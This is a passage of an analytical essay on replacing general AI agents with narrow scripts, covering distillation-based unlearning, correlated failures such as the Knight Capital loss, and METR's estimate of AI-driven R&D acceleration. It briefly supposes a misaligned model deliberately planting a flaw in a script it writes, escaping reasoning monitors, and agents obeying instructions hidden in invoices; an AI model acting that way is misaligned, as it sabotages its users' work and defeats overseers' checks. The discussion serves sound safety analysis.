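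A student can also lose abilities that its teacher still has. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but this often only suppresses it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested whether distillation removes the ability more thoroughly. The researchers suppressed Korean in models that knew Korean and English, and multiplication and division in models that knew all four arithmetic operations. They then trained new students from random weights to reproduce the suppressed models' outputs. The students' training text included Korean, but they learned only how the suppressed teacher responded to it.

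When the researchers tried to teach the missing abilities again, the students regained them much more slowly than the suppressed teachers did. The researchers also tested comparison models trained from the start on data without the unwanted material. To get about the same resistance to relearning with less computation, they had to partly scramble the suppressed model's weights with random noise and then repair it by distillation. This took 60% to 80% as much computation as the comparison models.

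The two results are consistent because the students started from different weights. A student with random weights learns only what the teacher's outputs contain, while one that shares the teacher's base model may learn more. A typical office specialist matches neither case. Its teacher is often a frontier model from another company, which makes subliminal learning less likely, but it starts from a general model that already has abilities the owner never asked for. Training it to read invoices does not guarantee that it has forgotten how to write a convincing fraudulent email. To lose such abilities reliably, it would have to start from random weights and learn language from a teacher that lacked them. The expense would be closer to that of training a new model than to that of a few hours of fine-tuning.

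### The agent that writes the policies

A general model that writes policies, like the agent that repairs the invoice script, has more influence than one that handles cases one at a time. This matters most if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users don't want. Such a model could deliberately put a flaw in a script. Software that monitors the model's reasoning would have to catch this while the model was writing the script, because the script produces no reasoning when it runs.

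Narrowing also makes the model easier to check. The invented company with a million runs has 2,043 programs to inspect instead of about 840,000 agent runs, and it can test each program as often as it likes before using it. Following Drexler's suggestion of competing systems, it could have a model from a different supplier look for flaws in each script, though two models that learned from similar data may overlook the same ones. Whether the company is safer overall depends on how good the checks are, and people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed faulty code that had passed the available tests.

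The 160,000 runs that stay with the agent may also be riskier than average, because they are the rare and unfamiliar cases in which a model is more likely to misjudge what its owner wants. Replacing the agent in 84% of runs may therefore reduce harmful actions by much less than 84%.

### One error in many copies

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest stock traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight hadn't used since 2003, and on the eighth server the setting still switched on that function.

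The old function split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and not retested the function, so it never stopped. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running the old function too.

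A system that only followed stored rules did all the damage, with no AI involved. Branwen cites the case to show why people can't easily step in, since a high-speed trading firm can't keep many people in the process and stay profitable. A simple guard would have helped, and the Commission faulted Knight for lacking adequate limits on its orders.

When many companies run copies of the same policy, its rare errors become more dangerous even if they don't become more frequent. Suppose 100 companies each write their own payment script, and each script has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others. On average, one company fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same script, and a flaw hits every copy at once, the average is still one failure a year, but there is a 1% chance each year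 that all 100 companies fail together. They may then overwhelm the banks and engineers who could have helped a single company.

General agents can also share a weakness, because many companies rent the same few models. If one of these models writes scripts for thousands of companies, the scripts may repeat the same mistake even though no two are identical. An agent doing the work itself at least has some chance of noticing that its 400th order looks odd.

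### Fewer agents in use, but not in existence

Replacing an agent with a narrow policy reduces only the risks that come from using agents, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in an invoice. The general model behind the agent still exists. The supplier keeps it on its servers and rents it to others, and if the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Narrowing doesn't stop criminals from misusing a general model or stealing its weights, and it doesn't affect what developers do with their own models internally. Even if scripts handled 99% of the world's office work, a single general model could be enough to write them all, and it would be as capable and dangerous as before.

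Narrowing could slow the development of new general models if it greatly reduced their suppliers' income. If all customers cut their spending by 73%, as the invented company did with unreviewed programs, suppliers would lose much of their income unless customers spent the savings on new work for agents. But suppliers also build better general models to use in their own research.

AI research is among the least stable kinds of work. Each successful experiment changes which experiment is worth doing next, and a method that has become routine no longer gives a laboratory an advantage. Some parts of the work stabilize, such as running a standard test on a new model, and researchers have long had scripts for those. People and general agents still choose what to try, write new code for it and interpret surprising results.

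The best outside evidence on how much AI already contributes comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR reached this estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

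Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complex work. METR still found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The 80% is the most disputed figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

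$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55}\times(\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the labor and nothing else changes, progress is only $2^{0.55}\approx1.46$ times as fast. Progress becomes twice as fast only if the computing power for experiments doubles too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its computing power as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's own share of the acceleration is then below half. The disagreement is partly about how to count AI's contribution, because on this argument AI was also the reason for buying more computing power.

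In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low despite this acceleration, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon. So far this resembles Drexler's forecast that AI would speed up AI research with people still involved, rather than through one agent that rewrites itself. But Drexler expected much of the help to come from specialized tools, whereas Anthropic's researchers presumably get most of their help from Claude, the same general model the company sells for office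 work.
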